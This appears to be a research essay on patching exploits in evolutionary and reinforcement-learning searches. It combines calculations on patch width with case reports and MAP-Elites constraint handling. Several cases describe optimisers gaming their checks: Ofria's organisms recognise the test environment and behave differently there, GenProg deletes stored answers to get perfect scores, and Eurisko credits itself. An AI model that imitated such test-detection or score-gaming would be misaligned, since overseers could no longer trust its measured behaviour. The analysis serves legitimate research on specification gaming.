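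One patch is always enough when the ratio w/r, the width of the winning region divided by the width of the patch, is below 1. Above 1, the number of patches needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At a ratio of 2, for example, ten dimensions require at least 1,024 patches.

Although simulators contain many small faults that one patch would close, most of the exploits a search finds are likely to be wide ones that survive narrow patches. Wide exploits are much easier to find. In ten dimensions, the broad hill's winning region has 10¹⁵ times the volume of the spike's, so a blind search will mostly find the hill unless the slope around the spike happens to guide it there.

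A single fault can also produce many spikes. If a rounding error gives a huge score at forty scattered settings, the experimenter may need forty patches, and each new winner may be far from the last one. This is near redirection by the single-change test, even though it would be far redirection if judged by distance, because the same error produces all forty spikes and one correction to the rounding would remove them.

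### Sequential niching

The closest precedent in evolutionary search is the method in *A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993), which runs a genetic algorithm repeatedly to find all the peaks of a function. After each run, the method lowers the score around the peak it found so that the next run will search elsewhere, much as an experimenter blocks an exploit after discovering it.

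Naicker (2006), in *Derating NichePSO*, sets out the details. The program keeps the original score F and a modified score M, which start out equal. When run t ends with best candidate y, the program multiplies M by a derating function G:

M_new(x) = M(x) × G(x, y)

One version of G is (s/r)^α when the distance s between x and y is less than r, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 at the old peak and rises to 1 at distance r, the niche radius. A larger α makes the depression deeper. The next run maximises the new M, and the program reports the result as a solution if its original score F is above a threshold.

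The method creates false peaks. In Naicker's illustration, the first run finds a real optimum, and the depression around it leaves a new peak on either side in the modified score. The second run finds one of these peaks. This is an instance of the edge theorem, though the method's users wanted the opposite result. In the worked example, derating with r = 0.5 and α = 1 produces the same seven exploits as the outright ban, because the modified score rises all the way to the edge of each depression.

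According to Naicker, Beasley and colleagues found that too small a niche radius introduces false optima, while too large a one can also lower and shift the real peaks, so that the program misplaces or rejects them. Gan and Warwick point out in *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms* that after many rounds of derating, nobody can tell whether a peak is real or a "phantom" that the derating created.

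Choosing the radius well takes knowledge that an experimenter rarely has. Gan and Warwick reproduce Kalyanmoy Deb's formula for q evenly spaced peaks, r = √d / (2q^(1/d)), where d is the number of dimensions and each dimension is scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the one-dimensional example, with two peaks between x = 0 and x = 10, the radius is 2.5, and a single patch of that size leads the search straight to x = 8. In ten dimensions with the same range, the radius is 14.75, but the two peaks are only 6 apart, so the patch would also cover the intended solution. The formula also requires the number of peaks, and nobody knows in advance how many exploits a simulator contains.

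Beasley and colleagues proposed correcting inaccurate peaks by improving each approximate solution with a local search on the original score. This search also helps sort outcomes. Starting from x = 2.5, it climbs back to x = 2, so the new winner is on the old exploit's hill. Starting from x = 8, it stays there. An experimenter could run this test after any patch by switching the patch off and letting the new winner improve in small steps. If the winner turns back into the old exploit, that is good evidence of near redirection, although the test would miss scattered spikes that share a mechanism.

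Later methods try to fit the depression to the shape of the hill. Wolny and Schaefer describe "fitness deterioration", which levels the central part of the area that drains into an optimum already found, so the search does not depend on one fixed radius. Naicker describes a different successor, "objective function stretching", which finds a solution, then removes all the peaks that score worse and leaves the better ones alone. This helps when the score is right, but when the best solution so far is an exploit, stretching removes the intended solution too.

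### Cuts that exclude one solution

Evolutionary search could favour near variants of a forbidden solution only because mutation makes small changes. Integer programming can help test this explanation because its standard methods can find the provably best solution without mutation. It deals with problems whose variables take whole-number values, often 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The narrowest possible patch in this field is an inequality that removes one solution and nothing else. Serra (2025), in *What is the Best Way to Do Something?*, gives it for n yes-or-no variables. If the unwanted solution is x̄, then

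Σ (over i with x̄ᵢ = 1) xᵢ + Σ (over i with x̄ᵢ = 0) (1 − xᵢ) ≤ n − 1

The left side counts the variables on which x agrees with x̄, so the inequality requires at least one variable to differ. Solving the problem again then gives an equally good solution if there is one, and otherwise the second best. Serra notes that people do this when the first answer is hard to implement because the model left out some real-world fact. An experimenter with an exploit is in a similar situation.

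In one well-studied family of problems, the second-best solution is very similar to the best. In *Diverse M-Best Solutions in Markov Random Fields*, Batra and colleagues (2012) studied models that assign a probability to every combination of many linked variables. They found that methods for listing the most probable combinations tend to return ones very similar to the top one and to each other. When the number of combinations is huge, they write, the next 10 to 50 are nearly identical to the best. They fixed this by adding a reward for differing from the earlier solutions. Their result supports the view that near variants win because of their scores, at least in models where changing one variable barely changes the total.

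Serra's main example shows both a narrow and a broad patch. A company wants the shortest route that visits five American cities and returns to its start. A first model requires only that one leg of the route leaves each city and one leg enters it. The best solution to this model is two separate loops instead of a single route, one between New York and Philadelphia and the other through Chicago, Houston and Los Angeles. If those last three cities are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and xᵢⱼ is 1 when the route goes from city i to city j, the narrow patch x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₃₁ ≤ 2 forbids the three-city loop in the direction 1, 2, 3. But the same loop in the opposite direction is equally short and needs its own patch.

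The broad patch requires at least one leg to go from the group {1, 2, 3} to the other two cities. It rules out both directions at once. Serra proves that it is strictly stronger than the two narrow patches combined, because it also removes fractional solutions that they allow. With such a rule for every group of cities, the solver returns a proper tour through all five.

There are soon too many groups to list in advance, so Serra's program starts without any of these rules and adds one whenever the solver produces a route with a separate loop. Some program-synthesis systems similarly add a test each time a candidate program fails. This patching after the fact works because each rule covers every loop through the same group of cities, and because the computer can check exactly whether a route is a single tour. Yudkowsky assumes that programmers have no such exact check for what they value.

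*Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) deals with problems in which one decision-maker moves first and a second one responds. An older cut removes all solutions with the same first move, while a newer one removes more at once by excluding all solutions that match on the part of the first move that affects the response, even if the rest of the move differs. The solver must find the best of these solutions before removing them, so it cannot lose a better one. An experimenter who bans a whole family of behaviours has no guarantee that the family contains nothing better than what they have already found.

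For continuous variables, the single-solution cut becomes ‖x − x̂‖ ≥ ε, which requires x to be at least ε away from the unwanted solution x̂. The patches in the worked example have the same form, with ε = 0.5. D'Ambrosio, Frangioni and colleagues show in *On Interval-subgradient and No-good Cuts* that such a cut can remove x̂ alone only if x̂ is isolated from other feasible points. In a continuous problem they consider, ε has to be small, so the cut excludes only a small part of the space. A designer who avoids removing anything useful will therefore leave the exploit's neighbours in place.

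### What decides the outcome

Four quantities determine what happens after a patch: the width of the exploit's winning region, the width of the patch, the score gap between the exploit and the best alternative, and the reach of the search.

If the exploit's score falls by c times the square of the distance, the winning region has radius w = √(Δ/c), so it widens as the gap Δ grows and narrows as the hill gets steeper. The experimenter can therefore also intervene by raising the score of the intended solution. If x = 8 scored 9 instead of 7, the gap would be 1, the winning region would shrink to a radius of 1, and three patches would be enough instead of seven. In ten dimensions, the minimum number of patches would fall from 248,832 to 1,024. An intended solution that scored 9.8 would win after the first patch. Raising the score this way requires a measurement that rewards the intended behaviour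 but not the exploit.

Everything so far has assumed a perfect search, but a real one may be unable to cross the valley. Suppose the experimenter forbids everything within 2 of the exploit. A perfect search would then find x = 8. A search that accepts only improvements, and starts from the edge at x = 4 with a score of 6, has to jump more than 3 units to find anything better. If its mutations never exceed 1 unit, it will stay at x = 4 indefinitely. This search can escape only if the patch has a radius of more than 2.8. A search that moves in tiny steps needs a patch of radius 3.25, which covers the exploit's slope down to the bottom of the valley. A search that ends up on the left edge, at x = 0, is worse off, because the forbidden region lies between it and the intended solution.

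So a search can settle on a near variant even though the intended solution scores higher. Random restarts would reveal this in the example. A search that climbs in small steps from a random start between 0 and 10 will reach x = 8 whenever it starts to the right of 5.25, which is 47.5 percent of the time. The search also doesn't need to make the jump if an archive already holds a candidate near x = 8.

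Limited reach can also hide an exploit until the search grows, which is Yudkowsky's delayed prediction in its simplest form. After six of the seven patches in the table, the only part of the winning region still open is a strip from about 0.27 to 0.5. Suppose the search scores 20 random points between 0 and 10 and reports the best one allowed. It misses the strip about 63 percent of the time and then usually returns a point near x = 8, so the experimenter records the exploit as closed. With 200 random points, the search hits the strip 99 percent of the time, and the exploit returns even though the score and the patches haven't changed.

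## Case reports of patched exploits in artificial evolution

The calculations suggest that narrow patches will repeatedly fail to stop a wide exploit, but that a single patch on the exploit's mechanism will stop it. Researchers have patched evolutionary searches for decades, and some have reported the results. Most of these reports come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which describes the patch and what followed for twelve searches. The thirteenth case is Eurisko, Lenat's wargame program.

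### Patches that ended the exploit

A single change fixed each exploit. Sims let his creatures settle before timing began so that they could not benefit from falling, and Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune shuffled the order of the food and poison so that their networks could not rely on it. Ellefsen's team also had a clue in the structure of their best networks, which had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, yet appeared to distinguish poison from food.

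Sims also ran into two faults in his physics simulator. When he tried to evolve swimmers, the simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he tried to evolve jumpers, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched such exploits, the creatures "eventually" evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physics, but they don't say how many patches this took.

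Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the time step so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out with a strong upward force, and this free energy made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

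The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells would sink into the ground less. The size limit alone might well have produced robots of exactly the minimum size that still vibrated a little, as we would expect from the edge theorem. The other two changes acted on the source of the energy. The same system produced gaits like an inchworm's and a horse's gallop, so the patch probably led to closure, although Lehman and colleagues don't give the order of events.

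In the video game NERO, players train robots that evolve while the game is running. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but during development the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine. Once the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It mutates the code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against,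 the scoring code gave perfect marks to every program in the population.

In the third case, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to avoid runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses no processor time, so these programs stayed within the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both runaway and sleeping programs, which makes this near redirection. Lehman and colleagues say that in all three cases, changes to the score or bans on certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs, but again they don't describe or count the changes.

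### Patches that led to another exploit

Peter Krčah's jumping creatures are the clearest case of a patch redirecting evolution to a nearby exploit. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs worked reasonably well, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, and static towers appeared only occasionally. He then scored the height of the block that had started lowest, and evolution produced a tall, top-heavy pole that scored by toppling over. The same body would have scored well under the first rule by standing still. The patch preserved the advantage of being tall, but a tall creature now had to topple to benefit from it. Lehman and colleagues record no further patch.

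Charles Ofria's case has the longest recorded series of patches. He worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. The ones that copy themselves fastest leave the most descendants, without anyone assigning them a score. An organism that performs certain computing tasks runs its code faster, so organisms normally evolve to perform them. To study how organisms withstand high mutation rates, Ofria needed to stop their replication rates from improving.

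Ofria had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received those inputs. Because they appeared not to replicate in the test, the system did not delete them, even though they replicated faster than ever outside it.

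He next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so that the organisms could not tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

Ellefsen's team and Ofria both used randomness as a patch, but it worked only for Ellefsen's team. Once the order of food and poison was random, a network that ignored the food could only guess, and guessing scored badly. In Ofria's test, an organism needed to be lucky only once per mutation, and a lineage that got through by luck kept its advantage. Ofria's third patch, which worked, directly measured what he wanted to prevent. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms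 were living normally, and removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Krčah never had such a measurement, because height gained by jumping is harder to compute than the position of a block.

William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It found one with extremely low energy in which all the atoms occupied the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model allowed this. The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping completely, but the next search found excellent low-energy results that violated another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

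Lehman and colleagues don't name the second law. If the atoms had moved slightly apart, this would be near redirection, but the description of "another edge case" suggests a separate fault in the model, so far redirection is more likely. The model may have had only two faults or many more, and nobody searched long enough to find out.

### Eurisko and the rule changes

Eurisko was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on up to 100 ships, and each ship had about 50 parameters. The game's designers had concluded from a detailed mathematical model that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most entrants brought something similar.

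Lenat, in *Nature of Heuristics III*, calls Eurisko's method "heuristically-guided evolution". The program mutated fleets, at first at random, and made them fight simulated battles. It soon began to extract rules from the results, such as that more armour was better, and used them to choose later mutations. After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat looked through the results, deleted rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and Eurisko with about 40 percent.

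The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It also took advantage of several oddities in the rules. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes fighters that needed no carrier because they carried just enough equipment to transport themselves to the battle, then threw it away. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back as fuel ships. The fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. It also had a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that it was practically impossible to hit. If the fleet was losing, that ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again.

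Eurisko also exploited the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Whether these designs were exploits depends on whose purpose counts. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleet did that. The directors wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and they did the patching. For 1982 they banned the self-transporting fighters, slowed down the swapping of ships and prohibited repairs. (In one article Lenat says that the new rules also made the unhittable ship illegal, and in the other that the repair ban made it nearly useless.)

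The 1982 fleet won as well. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, and a ship with massive weapons and no defence also played an important part. Lenat writes that the rule changes had introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. His example is a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

That remark is the winner's judgement, not a count, and he describes only one of the new loopholes in any detail. But it points to an effect missing from Yudkowsky's happiness example, where a penalty lowers the scores of some options and leaves the rest unchanged. A rule change in a wargame can also raise the value of designs that nobody was considering. The self-sinking ship may be a case of this. A fleet that can repair a slow, damaged ship has a reason to keep it, but without repairs the fleet may be better off destroying it. Krčah's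 new score had a similar effect, since toppling over earned nothing until he started measuring the lowest block.

The reader who brought up Eurisko under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* described it as an AI that found a nearby unblocked strategy several times. Lenat's articles support this only in part. Both fleets avoided large weapons, and the program carried over a general rule favouring nearly extreme designs. But the first fleet had heavy armour and the second had none, and the new loopholes depended on different rules from the old ones, which looks more like far redirection. "Several times" also overstates the case, because the rules were revised only once between the two fleets.

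A third round never took place. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the directors had announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the event. In the first year, he said, that would have been too little time for the program to settle on a winning fleet, but by 1982 it could reuse its general rules. After the second win, the directors told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away. He had expected more rule changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could throw away.

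### The count

The table treats an unspecified series of fixes as one patch. "Not described" means the account has too little detail about the patch to judge its breadth.

| Search | Patch | Breadth | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, walking | Creatures settle before timing starts | Broad | Closure |
| Sims, swimming | Fix to the physics | Not described | Closure |
| Sims, jumping | Fix to the collision code | Not described | Closure |
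| Krčah, jumping | Score the block that started lowest | Narrow | Near redirection |
| GenProg, sorting | New score or banned behaviour | Not described | Closure |
| GenProg, stored answers | New score or banned behaviour | Not described | Closure |
| GenProg, processor limit | 1. Limit on processor time | Narrow | Near redirection |
| | 2. New score or banned behaviour | Not described | Closure |
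| Ellefsen, food and poison | Random order | Broad | Closure |
| Ofria, digital organisms | 1. Delete mutants that are faster in a test | Narrow | Near redirection |
| | 2. Random test inputs | Narrow | Near redirection |
| | 3. Track replication along lineages | Broad | Closure |
| Punch, carbon | Prevent overlapping atoms | Narrow | Far redirection |
| Cheney, soft robots | Damping, minimum size, new time step | Broad | Probably closure |
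| NERO, walls | Fix for the wall-climbing bug | Not described | Closure |
| Eurisko, wargame | 1982 rules | Narrow | Far redirection |

Of the 16 patches, ten led to closure, four to near redirection and two to far redirection. Ten of the 13 searches eventually reached closure. The exceptions are Krčah's jumpers, Punch's carbon and Eurisko. In the last two, the people involved gave up after one failed patch.

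Sims's walkers, the food networks, the soft robots and NERO each needed only one patch. GenProg's processor-limit case needed at least two, and Ofria's organisms needed three. The other four searches stopped producing exploits after an unknown number of patches. Of the nine first patches whose results are known, four ended the exploits and five led to another. Judging by these cases, an experimenter would have slightly less than an even chance of fixing a problem at the first attempt, but fairly good prospects if they kept trying.

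Two of the rows are arguable because the researchers set up GenProg's processor limit and Ofria's first test in advance, not in response to an exploit. Without those rows, two near redirections and two far ones remain.

The reports moderately support Yudkowsky's claim that the next optimum resembles the forbidden one. In four of the six cases where a search found another exploit, the new one used the same mechanism as the old one. The new exploits were also about as useless as the old ones, except that Ofria's random inputs did slow his organisms down. The claim that problems recur after every patch has less support, since no series in the table goes beyond three patches. None of the accounts tests his prediction that problems can return after a delay, because nobody reran a well-behaved patched search with much more computing power to see whether the exploit came back.

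### Did broad patches work better?

All four broad patches led to closure, and none of the six narrow ones did. If breadth made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 210 times, but the evidence is much weaker than that figure suggests.

Anyone classifying these patches today already knows the outcomes, and that can affect the classification, as Ofria's second patch shows. The table lists it as narrow because a single later change, measuring replication in normal life, stopped both strategies. Before the rerun, an experimenter might reasonably have called it broad, because it removed the cue that any organism would need to recognise the test. On that reading, the gambling strategy that followed used a different mechanism, so the result becomes far redirection after a broad patch, and the record of broad patches falls to four out of five.

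The two labels also depend on each other. If a patch counts as broad because it removed a mechanism, the next exploit can't use that mechanism, so near redirection is impossible by definition. The cases can therefore test only whether broad patches lead to closure more often than to another exploit.

The six patches without a description matter even more, since all six led to closure. If they were all narrow, narrow patches worked six times out of 12, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12 percent of the time. Some of the six were probably broad. Lehman and colleagues write that Sims "first" used the simple method of calculating motion, which implies that he replaced it. But GenProg's users may have only banned programs from deleting files, which would be a narrow patch.

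Besides being broad, the successful patches were made by people who could tell when they had got it right. Sims, Cheney's team and the NERO developers were repairing simulators meant to imitate ordinary physics, and Ofria could measure replication exactly. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that patching becomes endless only if the programmers lack an exact specification of what they want. Punch's physicists are a partial counterexample. They knew the laws of physics very well, but their first patch still failed because their model departed from those laws in more than one place.

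### Reinforcement-learning cases

The newer collection by Dharna and colleagues includes four cases in which researchers patched an exploit found by a reinforcement learning agent and described the result. In two of them, the patch ended the exploitation.

An agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* earned a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from every screen it had seen before, which was meant to make it explore. It got out of the first room and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. The programmer raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent explored the rest of the map. The higher threshold ruled out rewards for every small animation in the game, so the programmer didn't have to list them.

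The other exploit that was closed off involved a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A learned controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists who ran the machine asked the team training the controller not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully. This ruled out every strategy that relied on those coils, including any that nobody had seen yet, and is close to Yudkowsky's advice to permit known-good strategies instead of penalising bad ones.

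In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the patch seems to have supplied part of the new exploit, much as the rule changes did for Eurisko. The hiders had originally won by picking up a wall and running backwards across an endless plain, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. After the researchers enclosed the plain, the seekers eventually learned to box surf, and the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The hiders could not have done this on the endless plain, because it had no corners.

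The StarCraft case is harder to classify because its two exploits may not have occurred in sequence. Researchers trained agents to control small armies in *StarCraft II* and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers patched this, the agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently, and the agents collected the reward. If this second exploit did follow the patch, it would be far redirection. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story of the second exploit, places it in the "first experiments", which did not have the extra rewards for damage. If he is right, it may have come before the shield patch or from a separate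 set of runs.

The newer stories include two closures, one far redirection and one uncertain case. This mix resembles the older stories, but four cases are too few to compare rates. Dharna and colleagues also chose their 26 anecdotes for being surprising. Researchers supplied 16 of them directly, and the rest came from interviews, papers and other public accounts.

### Selection and missing controls

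Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers are unlikely to submit a story about an exploit that they fixed by changing one line of code, unless the exploit itself was very funny. Patches that worked at once are therefore probably more common in practice than in the table.

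In the nine searches where the result of the first patch is known, four first patches led to closure and five to another exploit, a success rate of 44 percent. If researchers were five times as likely to report a search that produced a second exploit, the true ratio would be four closures to one redirection, and the first patch would work 80 percent of the time. The factor of five is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

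Selective reporting would also bias the record in the opposite direction, making patching look more successful than it is. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A researcher who needed six patches will often mention only the last, and one who gave up may publish nothing. Punch's story is valuable because failed collaborations rarely get published. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often patches succeed in general.

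Many exploits in the same collection have no recorded patch, though someone may have fixed them. One search designed an optical system with a lens more than 20 metres thick. Another, meant to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier, applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. A player in a five-in-a-row contest won by placing a piece so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board. Johnson also reports an exploit in Eurisko, which produced a rule that looked for the most valuable new ideas and entered its own name as their creator. This made the rule appear extremely valuable. He doesn't say what Lenat did about it.

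Even a complete and unbiased set of stories would lack controls. To know that a patch caused the change, an experimenter has to rerun the original search the same number of times without the patch, because an exploit may disappear by chance. Krčah's towers, for example, appeared only occasionally. If an exploit appears in one run out of five and a patch does nothing, three runs in a row will still be free of the exploit 51 percent of the time, and the experimenter will probably conclude that the patch worked. None of the 13 accounts describes such a control, and few give the number of runs.

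The same gap makes it hard to explain the redirections. Krčah ran a new set of experiments with the second score, so the toppling pole probably won because of its score and not because towers already filled the population. Ofria's organisms may have evolved further by the time he changed the test, and if he kept the same population, the gambling strategy could have evolved directly from the earlier one. Restarting from random organisms would have distinguished between the two explanations. Eurisko didn't start afresh in 1982, because it kept the general rules it had learned the year before.

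## Constraints and exploits in quality-diversity archives

Eurisko kept its general rules from one tournament to the next. MAP-Elites keeps much more, because its archive holds the best solution found for every combination of behaviours, including any that use an exploit the experimenter later forbids. The archive's contents therefore affect what the search finds after a patch.

### What a patch does to an archive

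In the earlier worked example, an exploit at x = 2 scores 10 and the intended solution at x = 8 scores 7. Suppose that the behaviour descriptor is x itself, cut into intervals one unit wide and centred on the whole numbers. A thorough run of MAP-Elites would fill the archive like this:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 7.75 | 9.75 | 10 | 9.75 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 7 | 6.75 | 4.75 |

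Cells 0 to 4 all beat the intended solution, and the drop at cell 5 marks the end of the exploit's hill. An experimenter who inspects those five elites and sees that they work the same way can forbid the whole range at once. The ordinary search needed seven patches because each run revealed only one point on the hill. If the experimenter instead forbids only the points within 0.5 of x = 2, cell 2 empties and nothing else changes. The new highest-scoring solutions, at x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, are already in the archive.

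The choice of descriptor makes a big difference. Suppose each candidate also has a second number, y, which doesn't affect the score, and the descriptor is y. Every cell then holds the exploit at x = 2, so the archive looks diverse but contains only one trick and lacks the intended solution. A narrow patch around x = 2 empties every cell, and each one refills with the best permitted solution with the same y, at x = 1.5 or x = 2.5. The experimenter therefore needs seven patches again.

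Refilling a cell also takes time because MAP-Elites keeps no runners-up. The cell stays empty until a mutated copy of another elite lands in it. That copy often comes from a neighbouring cell, where the elite may use the same exploit.

The cell empties only if the program rescores its occupant. If an experimenter adds a ban mid-run and scores only new candidates by the new rule, the exploit keeps its stored score of 10. The program then rejects every permitted candidate that scores less, and the exploit goes on producing offspring. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) addresses this problem for environments that change at unknown times. Its program re-evaluates some of the elites, either the oldest ones or those that new offspring are about to replace, and takes any difference from the stored values as a sign that the environment has changed. An elite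 whose descriptor has changed moves to a different cell. If that cell is occupied, the program has to re-evaluate the occupant, which may also move. An experimenter who has just made a patch knows when the change happened, and can rescore the whole archive if the simulations take little enough compute.

### Constraints on the descriptor, the design and the simulator

A constraint on the descriptor removes whole cells from the archive. If the experimenter bans gaits in which no foot touches the ground, the cell for zero contact disappears and the rest of the archive stays the same. A gait that differs from the banned one only by an occasional tap of one foot belongs in the neighboring cell, so the ban doesn't affect it.

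A constraint on the design, such as a minimum body size, leaves all the cells open but changes which designs can occupy them. The edge theorem applies within each cell, so if the constraint rules out an elite at the top of a broad, smooth fitness peak, the new elite will usually be a design that barely satisfies the constraint.

Changing the simulator can alter both the score and the descriptor of every candidate. If a physics fault supplied free energy, correcting it lowers the score of every elite that relied on the fault, whatever cell it is in. Changing the simulator is the most promising form of broad patch for an archive, but it also makes the old contents least reliable, because elites can be in the wrong cells as well as have the wrong scores. If several belong in the same cell, the archive keeps only one of them.

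### The feasible-infeasible version

Some searches deliberately keep solutions that break the rules and breed them towards compliance. The idea comes from a two-population genetic algorithm that Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) study in *On a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) genetic algorithm for constrained optimization*. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* describes another scheme, in which every feasible parent must mate with an infeasible one.

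*Talakat* (2018) brought the two populations into MAP-Elites by keeping a feasible and an infeasible population in each cell. It generates levels for video games in which the player dodges dense patterns of bullets. Plain MAP-Elites had given poor results because the scripts that describe a level could create millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second.

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments*, used two complete archives instead. Their later work on interactive design applies the method to floor plans for an apartment. A plan is feasible if, among other things, each room forms one connected region, its area is close enough to what the user asked for, and every interior path is at least half a metre wide. The descriptor records how compact the rooms are and how close the walls come to meeting at right angles. The search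 works as follows:

1. Generate 100 floor plans, test each against the constraints, and put it in the feasible or the infeasible archive.
2. Choose a parent from the feasible archive on one turn and from the infeasible archive on the next.
3. Mutate the parent by damaging part of the plan, for example by deleting a room, and then repairing it.
4. Test the child against the constraints to decide which archive it belongs in, whichever archive its parent came from. Its descriptor gives the cell.
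5. In the feasible archive, the child replaces the occupant if its rooms match the requested areas more closely. In the infeasible archive, it replaces the occupant if it comes closer to satisfying the constraints.

This procedure samples heavily near the edge of the permitted region. After a long run, the elites in the infeasible archive will tend to be candidates that only just break a rule. Suppose they all sit at the boundary, the boundary is roughly flat there, and mutation adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Half of their children will then be feasible, and about 95 percent of those will lie within 2σ of the boundary. Since half of all parents come from the infeasible archive, nearly a quarter of all new candidates will be feasible and within 2σ of the boundary.

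A candidate that barely satisfies the constraint stays in the archive only while it has the highest score in its cell. If the intended solution belongs in the same cell and scores higher, it will replace that candidate once the search finds it. Breeding from nearly feasible solutions helps the search find barely compliant solutions sooner, but higher-scoring solutions can still replace them.

An exploit can also lose its place in the infeasible archive if the program can measure how badly a candidate breaks the rule. Under a rule that the torso must stay at least 40 centimetres high, an exploit that drops to 20 centimetres loses its place to a mediocre walker that dips to 39. If the test only gives a yes or no answer, as it might for a rule such as "Do not use this bug", no violator is closer to compliance than another, so nothing can displace the exploit. It keeps its cell and may remain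 a parent for the rest of the run.

### Constraint violation as the descriptor

Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, put feasible and infeasible solutions in the same archive and used the constraint violations as the descriptor. Each constraint is one dimension of the grid, with five intervals: no violation, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and above 1. The grid has 25 cells for a problem with two constraints and 625 for one with four. The finished map shows the best score found for each combination of violation levels.

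An experimenter could use such a map to examine a patch. If the score climbs steadily as the violation grows, the search has probably been stopped at the edge of a broad hill. If only one distant cell has an outstanding score, the exploit may be isolated, and the rule could perhaps be relaxed without allowing the exploit again. The map can't show whether the best feasible solution is itself another exploit, because it records only violations of existing rules.

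Fioravanzo and Iacca tested the method on 18 standard problems from a 2010 competition, in versions with 10 and 30 variables. They ran each version 25 times, with 200,000 evaluations per run for 10 variables and 600,000 for 30. They tried small mutations, large mutations, and small mutations combined with crossover, and the last found feasible solutions most often.

MAP-Elites found a feasible solution in every run, with all three settings, on five of the 18 problems. These five have only inequality constraints, which leave some room for error. It never found a feasible solution on seven others, six of which have equality constraints and one of which has a feasible region with almost no volume. The two best specialised algorithms had found feasible solutions in every run on nearly all 18 problems. Even where MAP-Elites always succeeded, its best scores were usually several orders of magnitude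 worse than those of the leading algorithm.

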